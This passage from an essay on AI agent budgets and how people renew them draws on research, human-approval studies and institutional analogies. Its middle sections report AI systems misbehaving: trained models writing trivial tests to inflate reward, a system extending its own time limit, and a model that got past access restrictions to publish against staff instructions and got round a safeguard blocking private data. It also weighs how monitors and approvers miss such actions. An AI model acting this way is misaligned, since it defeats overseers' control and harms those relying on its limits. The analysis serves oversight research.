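Like the forecasting experiment, this one doesn't test renewal. The total budget was fixed at the start of each run, and Lamb and colleagues leave mid-run budget changes to future work. If the owner added 20 steps when two remained, a trained agent would see 22 steps left and might carry on as it would under a generous budget. Training on such increases would be riskier. If the developer often added 20 steps at the last moment and rewarded only the final result, an agent that wasted its first 20 steps would usually recover. Training would then do little to discourage the waste and might teach the agent to rely on the extension.

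### Cooperating with a later self

Developers can also lengthen an agent's horizon while rewarding it only for the present. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
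|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 immediately and raises it by 1 at the next step, much as rewriting the payment code hurts it in this episode and helps it in later ones. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. But defecting earns more at any single step, so an agent that cares only about the current reward should always defect.

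Krueger and colleagues trained agents with a discount factor of zero, so only immediate reward counted. With ordinary training, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often became common, even though the reward and discount factor had not changed. An agent descended from cooperators benefits from its own earlier moves, so it scores well at selection and is copied. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely.

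Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, which left no time for cooperating to bring a benefit before the agents were compared. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection still favours cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so is probably collecting the benefit now. They found the same effect without selection in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly compares the reward of 0 for cooperating twice in a row with the −0.5 for defecting twice in a row. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

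The remedy was to move each agent to a different copy of the game after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations with frequent selection. In a simulated news service, selection produced programs that predicted readers' clicks more accurately but also changed readers' interests faster, and moving the programs around didn't prevent this change.

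These agents were simple. The one in the game had a single adjustable number, and its reward covered one move rather than a million tokens of work. The experiment therefore demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it affects language models. However, the mechanism needs only a comparison over a longer period than the reward covers, such as keeping whichever version of the shop's agent does best over fifty episodes.

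### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A short horizon can lead an agent to neglect worthwhile work whose benefits come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that lets people reward such work in advance if they understand it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward and the rewards that follow, often discounted:

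*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA scores it by its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be:

*r*₁ + *a*₁

Suppose each episode in the shop counts as one step, and rewriting the payment code loses 10 now and gains 1 in each of the next 20 episodes. Ordinary training across the chain scores the rewrite at −10 + 20 = 10 and encourages it, even if nobody understands the new code. Under MONA, an engineer reads the plan before seeing any results. If she values its future benefit at 15, the agent gets −10 + 15 = 5 and training encourages the rewrite. If she sees no use in it, the score stays at −10.

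The overseer has to predict the outcome instead of waiting to observe it. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depends on observed outcomes, the agent can again learn harmful multi-step plans, even though it is trained to optimize only one step ahead. Later results would then reward earlier actions through the overseer's approval.

In the paper's clearest experiment on MONA, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Writing correct tests earned a reward, but nothing checked whether the tests were demanding. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example by choosing cases that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were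 much better. The pattern held over ten training runs of each method.

An agent in a long chain could have a similar opportunity. In its first episode, the shop's agent might build the benchmark that the owner later uses to judge whether another million tokens is worthwhile. A benchmark that overstates small improvements would make every later episode look productive. If training rewards results over the whole chain, it can teach the agent to build such a benchmark. MONA removes this reward for planning ahead unless the overseer is persuaded to approve the benchmark.

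MONA's main gap is that it leaves agents an incentive to persuade their raters. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it can still gain by influencing the approval of its current action, for instance by making a human rater expect a good outcome. Exaggerating a closing summary takes only one step, so MONA does nothing to discourage it if the person who reads the summary also supplies the training reward. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent has no long-term plans. It only stops this stage of training from encouraging them, and an agent could have acquired them elsewhere.

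MONA's drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies that people can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues compare these strategies with move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, and an overseer would probably have marked it down. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged the risks from existing systems too small to justify this drawback. They advised against using MONA on those systems but recommended research on it for more capable ones.

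### Agents that worked around a limit

Outside such experiments, agents have also tried to get around limits. In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. When one experiment took longer than the researchers allowed, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster.

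This amounts to an attempted renewal without a renewal decision. The system's task was to get the experiment to finish, and a longer limit was one way to do that, much as a programmer might routinely raise a timeout. The attempt therefore doesn't establish that the system wanted to keep running. Because the system had access to the setting that limited it, the time limit worked more like an advisory budget than a hard cap.

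OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case with a much more capable model and firmer barriers. The internal model was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It often kept trying when it met a restriction in its working environment, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

In one test, the model looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, a task that is also a public competition among outside researchers. OpenAI's staff told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the competition's instructions, which were to publish results. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then published its result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and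 six later record-setting entries cite it. Ending the run or refusing to renew it couldn't have undone the disclosure.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a safeguard blocked it, it found a way around the safeguard and openly told the user so in its comments. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the whole isn't. An owner who approves an agent's commands one by one could therefore miss a problem that a reader of the whole episode would notice.

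Cases like these can disprove claims such as that agents always stop when something blocks them, but they can't show how often agents keep going, because neither company says how many comparable runs had no incident, and people are more likely to report striking ones. The causes are also uncertain. The model that published its result had conflicting instructions, and OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Either incident could have happened without the model planning to gain time or influence. The comparison with earlier models, which gave up on publishing when they met the same restriction, is somewhat stronger evidence, but it covers only one task.

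OpenAI attributes the incidents largely to persistence, and repeated renewal makes an agent more persistent whatever its goals are. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance in each episode of finding a weakness in the barriers around it. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, over ten episodes and about 64 per cent over fifty. An owner who considers only the next million tokens at each renewal will see a 2 per cent risk every time and miss the cumulative risk. If the agent keeps notes on what has already failed, its chances may improve with each attempt.

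After these incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. The user then reviews the paused session and decides whether to continue. That decision resembles a budget renewal, except that the agent's conduct triggers it rather than an exhausted budget.

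OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. Because the replays were few and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing each time, they are limited evidence about new situations. They also tested whether the monitor would raise an alarm, but not whether the user who received it would read the record carefully before letting the model continue.

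## How carefully people approve

After its incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a run, but a person still decides whether the run continues. The shop's owner makes the same decision each time a budget runs out. If she would approve any request, the budget doesn't really limit the agent, even if the software enforces it strictly.

Most of the evidence on how carefully people approve what agents do concerns smaller decisions than budget renewals, such as whether an agent may run a particular command. The largest studies come from Anthropic, which sells the agent studied, and cover commands, plans and interruptions but not renewals. Evidence on granting more money after a first grant comes from older experiments with business students and from companies that ration their staff's use of AI.

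### One dangerous command

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to *auto mode*, in which a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, decides instead. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

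A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused an AI agent's commands when prompted. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved.

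Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
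| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Using a tester's review alongside the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The natural explanation is that people stop reading after approving dozens of harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the drop may also partly reflect a change in the group, if people who click quickly get through more prompts.

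With over a thousand testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how well the setting matches real work. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than the shop's owner would be, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may just have refused commands often.

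The comparison also favours the classifier because its job is to block destructive or irreversible actions like the ones in the experiment. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering article, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The engineers said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

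Some evidence from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing different work.

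These results suggest that if a renewal request appears in the same kind of box as the commands, after the shop's owner has clicked "approve" two hundred times that day, she may well click it again. The results don't show how she would respond to a daily report that includes a request for money.

The two approvers in the experiment also had different information. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent writes about them. Anthropic removed the agent's text so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the classifier did worse in tests when the engineers put that text and the tool results back. The owner, by contrast, often relies on the agent's closing summary.

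### Three per cent of commands, 39 per cent of plans

According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. An earlier engineering article gave the figure as 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. A plan is a larger decision than a command, it comes up less often, and it's written for a person to read. If these features explain the difference, that is encouraging for renewals, which are also large, infrequent decisions.

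However, users may reject plans more often than commands because more plans deserve rejection, even if they check both with equal care. If a user never rejects a good request, her rejection rate is the share of requests that are bad multiplied by the share of bad requests that she catches. Suppose she catches half of the bad requests of either kind. If she rejects 3 per cent of commands and 39 per cent of plans, then 6 per cent of commands and 78 per cent of plans are bad.

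A "bad" plan here only means one that the user wants changed, so having that many is less extreme than it sounds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some reason to think that agents often start without knowing what the user wants. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). When users interrupted it, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct something (32 per cent). A plan brings out these disagreements before work starts, when changing course takes little work.

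The command figure has a similar problem. If users caught bad commands only as often as the testers did, and refused nothing else, 22 per cent of all commands would have to be bad to produce a 3 per cent refusal rate (0.03/0.136). That seems unlikely, since Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. Either users catch a larger share of bad commands than the testers did, or they refuse many commands for reasons other than danger. A user might refuse a harmless command because she would rather run the tests later.

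Refusal rates therefore can't show how carefully people approve requests unless someone knows which requests were bad. The tester experiment provided that information for commands, and researchers could get it for plans and renewals by planting bad requests. The 39 per cent figure shows that people who approve nearly every command don't approve everything.

Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a renewal, because the agent can revise the plan and carry on. So even if renewals got as much attention as plans, the shop's owner might refuse far fewer than 39 per cent of them and ask for changes to the rest.

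### Larger budgets or more decisions

The explanation for the gap affects how large a budget should be. With larger budgets, people make fewer renewal decisions and might consider each one more carefully, but the agent also spends more before anyone checks on it.

Suppose the shop's agent starts to waste its tokens, for example by tuning the benchmark instead of the checkout, and the owner has the same chance *q* of noticing from each report after that. She takes 1/*q* decisions on average to notice, and the agent uses one budget before each decision, so with a budget of *B* tokens the expected waste is *B*/*q*. The 0.05 and 0.17 in the table come from the tester experiment and are used here for illustration.

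| Budget in tokens | Chance of noticing at each decision | Expected decisions | Expected tokens wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 5.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 million |

Increasing the budget tenfold wastes more tokens unless the owner becomes at least ten times as likely to notice the waste. People reject plans 13 times as often as they refuse commands. If closer attention explained all of that difference, and budgets worked the same way, the larger budget would waste slightly fewer tokens. If even a third of the difference came from plans being worse, the smaller budget would waste fewer, though the owner would have to make many more decisions.

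The formula is optimistic in one respect, since an owner who misses the problem in one report will probably miss it in the next. The agent describes its work the same way each time, and she reads it with the same assumptions. A few inattentive owners can then approve very long chains of runs, which raises the average waste.

### Approving in advance

Many people no longer see most of the approval prompts. A Claude Code user can write an *allow rule*, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

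Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of them allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The 97 per cent approval rate covers only the prompts that users still saw. When a user writes a rule for the commands she always approves, those commands drop out of the count. The remaining prompts should be more doubtful on average, yet users approved nearly all of them.

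A standing rule for renewals would set the renewal probability *p* to 1, as the script in a basic Ralph loop does. The allow rules suggest that people automate decisions that come up often and that they nearly always make the same way. So an owner who gets a request every ten minutes is more likely to write a renewal script than one who gets a request every day.

Replacing the owner with Anthropic's classifier wouldn't restore the limit. The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised, so it would allow another million tokens to be spent on harmless, useless changes to the checkout. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. An owner can similarly treat her first grant as a reason for the second, although she knew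 less about the job when she made it.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's February study is more favourable to people who stop approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 completed sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

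Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval of every action would slow people down and might not improve safety.

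Anthropic's data fit that account, but they are also consistent with users supervising less. Beginners can correct the agent when a prompt appears, and the study doesn't count that as an interruption. Once they turn the prompts off, they can only correct it by interrupting. The increase in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent could therefore include corrections that users previously made at prompts, without any added scrutiny. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusual, and may have worked this way from the start.

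Run length matters too. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at her desk when it ended. The 99.9th-percentile length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the user base had doubled, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

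Some runs are now much longer than that. According to Anthropic, Nuro, a self-driving company, has agents work overnight to improve scores on its evaluations and hands the finished changes to engineers in the morning. This is close to the shop's task, since there is usually a slightly better score to find. The engineers can't interrupt a run while they are asleep, but they can still reject the result.

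Whether an owner can rely on intervening depends on what happens if she does nothing. Suppose her agent starts at 10 p.m. and uses a million tokens every two hours. With a hard cap of one million tokens and no automatic renewal, it stops at midnight and is still idle when she checks at 8 a.m. If a program renews the budget unless she intervenes, the agent has used five million tokens by then. She was entitled to intervene all night, but the budget could limit the agent only while she was awake and watching. With the hard cap, she loses eight hours of possible work.

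An owner who is watching also needs a reason to step in. In the study, 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. These two reasons, the closest to refusing more budget, account for 24 per cent of interruptions, or about 2 per cent of an experienced user's turns if her reasons for interrupting match the average. Most of the other common reasons were about redirecting the work.

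Diminishing returns are especially hard to spot by reviewing one turn at a time. When an episode cuts the checkout time from 116 milliseconds to 114, no single turn looks wrong. The owner has to compare the whole episode's result with its cost, and a renewal decision prompts her to do that. Anthropic's case against approving every action therefore applies only weakly to renewals, which are few and come with a result to judge.

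Intervention can also come too late, as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Agents work quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow before anybody notices it. A budget at least limits how long this can go on unattended.

On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, the study found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks are also the most likely to exhaust a budget, so a renewal may be one of the few times anyone checks on them.

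Agents provide some of the checks themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Lin and colleagues found that agents are slow to recognise failure. A hard cap applies even when the agent hasn't recognised a problem.

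### Paying for a project a second time

Laboratory research on second grants goes back fifty years. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some first chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. They then saw the next five years' results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Others made only the second decision, after being told someone else had made the first.

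In one experiment, students committed the most money when they had made the first choice themselves and it had turned out badly. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among students who had made the first choice, those who saw bad results put 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million, into the division they had chosen, while those who saw good results put in 46.0 per cent, or $9.2 million. Psychologists call this pattern *escalation of commitment*. It differs from the economists' account of refinancing, in which a funder without this bias still has a reason to pay.

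For the shop, this would mean that an owner who chose the task and wrote the objective is more likely to renew after a bad episode than somebody who inherited the agent. One explanation is self-justification. Stopping would mean admitting that the first million tokens were her mistake, while renewing gives her a chance to show that her original decision was right.

The result has not replicated reliably. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw found the strongest effect, and their 96 participants reinvested an average of 46 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent in Staw's study. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's materials and changed the subject to advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom made the first decision themselves. They labelled the results as yearly in some versions and quarterly in others, to test whether people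 would be more patient when less time had passed. The table shows the share of the new money that went to the division the student had originally chosen.

| Experiment | After bad results (%) | After good results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Staw: research and development | 64.8 | 46.0 |
| Advertising, yearly, MBA students | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Advertising, yearly, undergraduates | 55.5 | 64.8 |
| Advertising, quarterly, undergraduates | 64.3 | 53.6 |
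| Advertising, yearly, New Zealand students | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| Advertising, quarterly, New Zealand students | 58.1 | 54.2 |
| Product design, yearly, New Zealand students | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Product design, quarterly, New Zealand students | 47.5 | 56.3 |

In five of the seven comparisons, students reinvested less after bad results than after good ones. The two exceptions were both quarterly advertising decisions, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some groups had as few as 11 people, so the individual comparisons could easily have missed a modest effect. Averaged across all seven, reinvestment was 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones.

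A larger attempt to replicate Staw's result also failed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the original scenario into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people online. Participants gave more to the more successful product, but having made the first decision themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's and had a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect.

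The Polish version left out one step from Staw's study, which had asked students who made the first decision to explain it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it wasn't part of the hypothesis and might affect the result by making people remember their reasons better. If writing a justification is what commits people, an owner who only types a goal would be less prone to escalation than a manager who had to write a business case for the agent.

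More recent work hasn't settled the question. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022 alongside the failed Polish replication. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. An owner has no good reason to assume either that she has this bias or that she is free of it.

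Staw's task is the closest laboratory match to a renewal decision, since the same person funds the same project again after seeing how it went. But the students had to spend all $20 million and could only choose how to divide it, while the shop's owner can keep her money. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the students didn't have enough information to work out which investment was better, so nobody could call either choice a mistake. The shop's owner often does have a benchmark to judge her decision against.

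Repetition may also weaken the effect. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which escalation appeared at first but faded when the bad news continued. If this holds for agent budgets, escalation would explain an extra budget or two after a failure better than it explains a chain of fifty. Agents also rarely deliver results as clear as those in the experiments. For example, an agent might report that the checkout is two milliseconds faster and a breakthrough is close, which isn't obviously bad news.

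Evidence from outside the laboratory is somewhat more favourable to the theory. The encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, by Kelly and Milkman, describes a study in which banks that changed executives were more likely to stop holding on to problem loans. It also mentions basketball teams that gave top draft picks more playing time than the players' performance justified. These decisions had real stakes, but other explanations are possible. A new bank executive, for example, can blame the bad loans on their predecessor.

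Kelly and Milkman add that people find it harder to abandon a project as it nears completion, regardless of how much they have already spent. Finishing starts to replace the original aim, such as making a profit. An agent's claim that it is nearly done would therefore be persuasive even to an owner who ignores past spending, and agents tend to underestimate the work left. Kelly and Milkman's advice includes having somebody new decide on further money and reminding decision-makers what the investment was for.

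Refusing a renewal can also hurt a person's reputation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people in total. Observers considered decision makers who stuck with their course more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. A manager who stops a colleague's agent after three disappointing episodes may look unreliable even if stopping was the right financial decision.

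### When staff run out of tokens

Companies that ration AI make decisions much more like budget renewals, because real people use up an allowance and ask for more. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, from November 2026, cites a Bloomberg report that Apple is limiting each engineer to $200 of AI use a day and may cut the allowance for other staff to $25. An engineer who used the full amount on 250 working days would spend $50,000 a year. Engineers can't exceed the cap within a day, but they get a new allowance the next morning without anyone reviewing what the last one achieved.

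PMG, an American media agency, sets a daily AI spending limit of $50. According to Digiday, employees who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using different models. A PMG director described this as a chance to bring a human into the loop. Talking to employees at that point may well improve how they use AI, but neither outcome he mentioned is a refusal.

At Brainlabs, another agency, an employee who reaches the spending limit for her tier goes through her work with the head of her department, who moves her up a tier if the work is good. This is the fullest review in these accounts, because the approver sees the output as well as the request.

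Raising the tier also makes reviews less frequent. Suppose the first tier allows $100 and each later tier doubles the allowance. An employee who passes three reviews has had allowances of $100, $200, $400 and $800, or $1,500 in all. With a fixed allowance of $100, spending that much would have taken 14 reviews. Brainlabs may reasonably want to check its proven staff less often. For an agent, the same scheme relies on good results early in a task predicting good results later, which is doubtful when the easy improvements come first.

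Some caps change which tasks people give to AI. Roast, a performance marketing agency, has limited its staff's tokens since March 2026. Its head of innovation told Digiday that the limit had stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive jobs that other software could do better. A limit can therefore help even if the company raises it on request, as Roast does in busy periods, provided people take it seriously before they ask for more.

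Company-wide limits have been less successful. An executive at the consulting firm EY told IT Brew's *Pros share what to do when you're running out of tokens* that many organisations were using up their 2026 token budget within two or three months, a pace that would bring the year's spending to four to six times the planned amount. They then had to cut back or find more money. At the software company AnswerRocket, the head of data science watches for overruns and decides whether each one was a one-off or calls for a larger plan.

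Users can also get round a limit without asking anybody. CJ Combs, a consultant, had almost 14 hours to wait for his next allowance when IT Brew interviewed him. When he reaches a limit, he waits, pays for extra usage, or moves the work to another company's product. Moving can feel like starting from scratch. A refusal from one supplier therefore needn't end a chain, although the next episode may lose much of its carry-over.

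These accounts come from interviews with a few firms, and the allowances cover an employee's work in general rather than one agent's objective. The managers describe how people get more tokens but not what share of requests they turn down.

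## What other institutions show about routine renewal

Firms that ration tokens rarely publish how often they refuse requests. Governments and courts leave a better record, because presidents must publish a notice to extend an emergency and judges must write an order to extend a detention. As with agent budgets, each period has a fixed end, but the total length depends on whether someone renews it.

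### National emergencies in the United States

When a US president declares a national emergency, he gains powers under other laws, such as the power to freeze a foreign government's property. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless he publishes a notice in the 90 days before that date and sends it to Congress. A presidential message reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) explains this rule.

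Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had simply stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes how a Senate committee set out to study the only emergency it knew of, declared in 1950, and found three more, including one about a 1970 postal strike.

Far more than four national emergencies are now in force. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, lists 91 declarations up to June 2026 in its table *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Of these, 47 appear to be in force: 44 have been renewed at least once, and three are still in their first year. Some entries are hard to classify because no president formally ended or renewed them. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an article in the newsletter The Preamble, puts the number in force at 48. In February 2019, 30 were in force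 and another 21 were no longer in effect, according to a Congressional Research Service count reported in Aftergood (2019), *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*.

The oldest US national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared it over Iran during the hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it into a 48th year. The notice gives two reasons: relations with Iran have not yet normalised, and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. Both have been true at every renewal since 1981. They may be good reasons, but they don't indicate what would end the emergency.

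The Brennan Center's table also allows a rough estimate of the renewal probability *p*. In the year to 24 June 2026, President Trump renewed 44 emergencies and revoked one, the older of two on Syria. That makes *p* 44/45, or 0.98, and implies that an emergency lasts 45 years on average. Five orders from early 2025 passed their first anniversary with no renewal notice in the table. If all five lapsed, *p* falls to 0.88 and the average life to about eight years. Some of the five only extended an earlier emergency, so they may not have needed a notice. The estimate also covers only one year under one president.

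Emergencies do end, usually because a president revokes them once the situation has changed. The emergency over Nicaragua ended in March 1990 and the one over South Africa in July 1991. Far fewer end because nobody renewed them. The 2009 flu emergency probably did, since no president seems to have renewed or revoked it. The Brennan Center records another, on Russian uranium, as expiring in June 2013, but a new emergency had covered the same property for a year by then, which was in effect like clearing an agent's goal and setting the same one again.

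A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed by accident when its extension ran out in January 2018. The next notice didn't appear until March, but the president continued the emergency anyway, and it is still in force.

### The reviews that Congress was meant to hold

Congress intended to review emergencies regularly, not leave renewal to the president alone. Under the Act, as published by GovInfo, every six months each House "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that "we are consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

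The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations met twice in 1980 to consider ending the new emergency over Iran, and both times decided against it. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting, about any emergency, until a member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006. When the Service published its report in February 2025, the Iran emergency alone had lasted 90 six-month periods. In practice, Congress treats the six-month rule as permission to vote rather than a duty, and nothing happens if it doesn't meet.

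Up to that date, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. Congress took some action on 13, and one, signed by President Biden, became law and ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Congress also voted in 2019 to end the emergency at the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress did not reach the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override him.

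The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that didn't go to the president, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of procedure unconstitutional. Congress then switched to resolutions that the president can veto. As a result, the president can renew an emergency with a page of text, but Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end it over a veto. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) would have ended an emergency unless Congress passed a law to renew it, but the bill didn't become law.

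Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official who worked on the sanctions that followed the attacks of 2001. She wrote that nobody decided the arrangement should be permanent, and that presidents kept renewing it because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". This is one person's account, but it explains how a chain of renewals can continue without anyone deciding that it should.

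### Thirteen contracts in eleven years

In European Union law, a job normally has no end date. Employers may offer fixed-term contracts, but an employer who keeps renewing them gets a permanent worker without the protections of a permanent job. Clause 5 of the agreement attached to Directive 1999/70/EC is meant to prevent this. Personnel Today lists its three remedies:

- objective reasons that justify a renewal
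- a maximum total duration for successive contracts
- a maximum number of renewals.

Kamanabrou (2017) explains in a comparison of national laws that member states must adopt one or more of these. Only the second remedy limits the total duration by itself. A limit of three renewals allows four months of work if each contract lasts a month, and 20 years if each lasts five years. If the law requires only an objective reason for each renewal, the chain can continue for as long as the employer has one.

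Bianca Kücük's case tested that rule. She was a clerk at the Cologne District Court and worked on 13 successive contracts over 11 years, covering for permanent staff who were on maternity leave or otherwise absent, according to Legal-Island's *Kucuk v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen [2012]* (2012). Each contract had a true reason, because a particular colleague was away. Kücük argued that 11 years of such absences showed that the court needed another permanent clerk.

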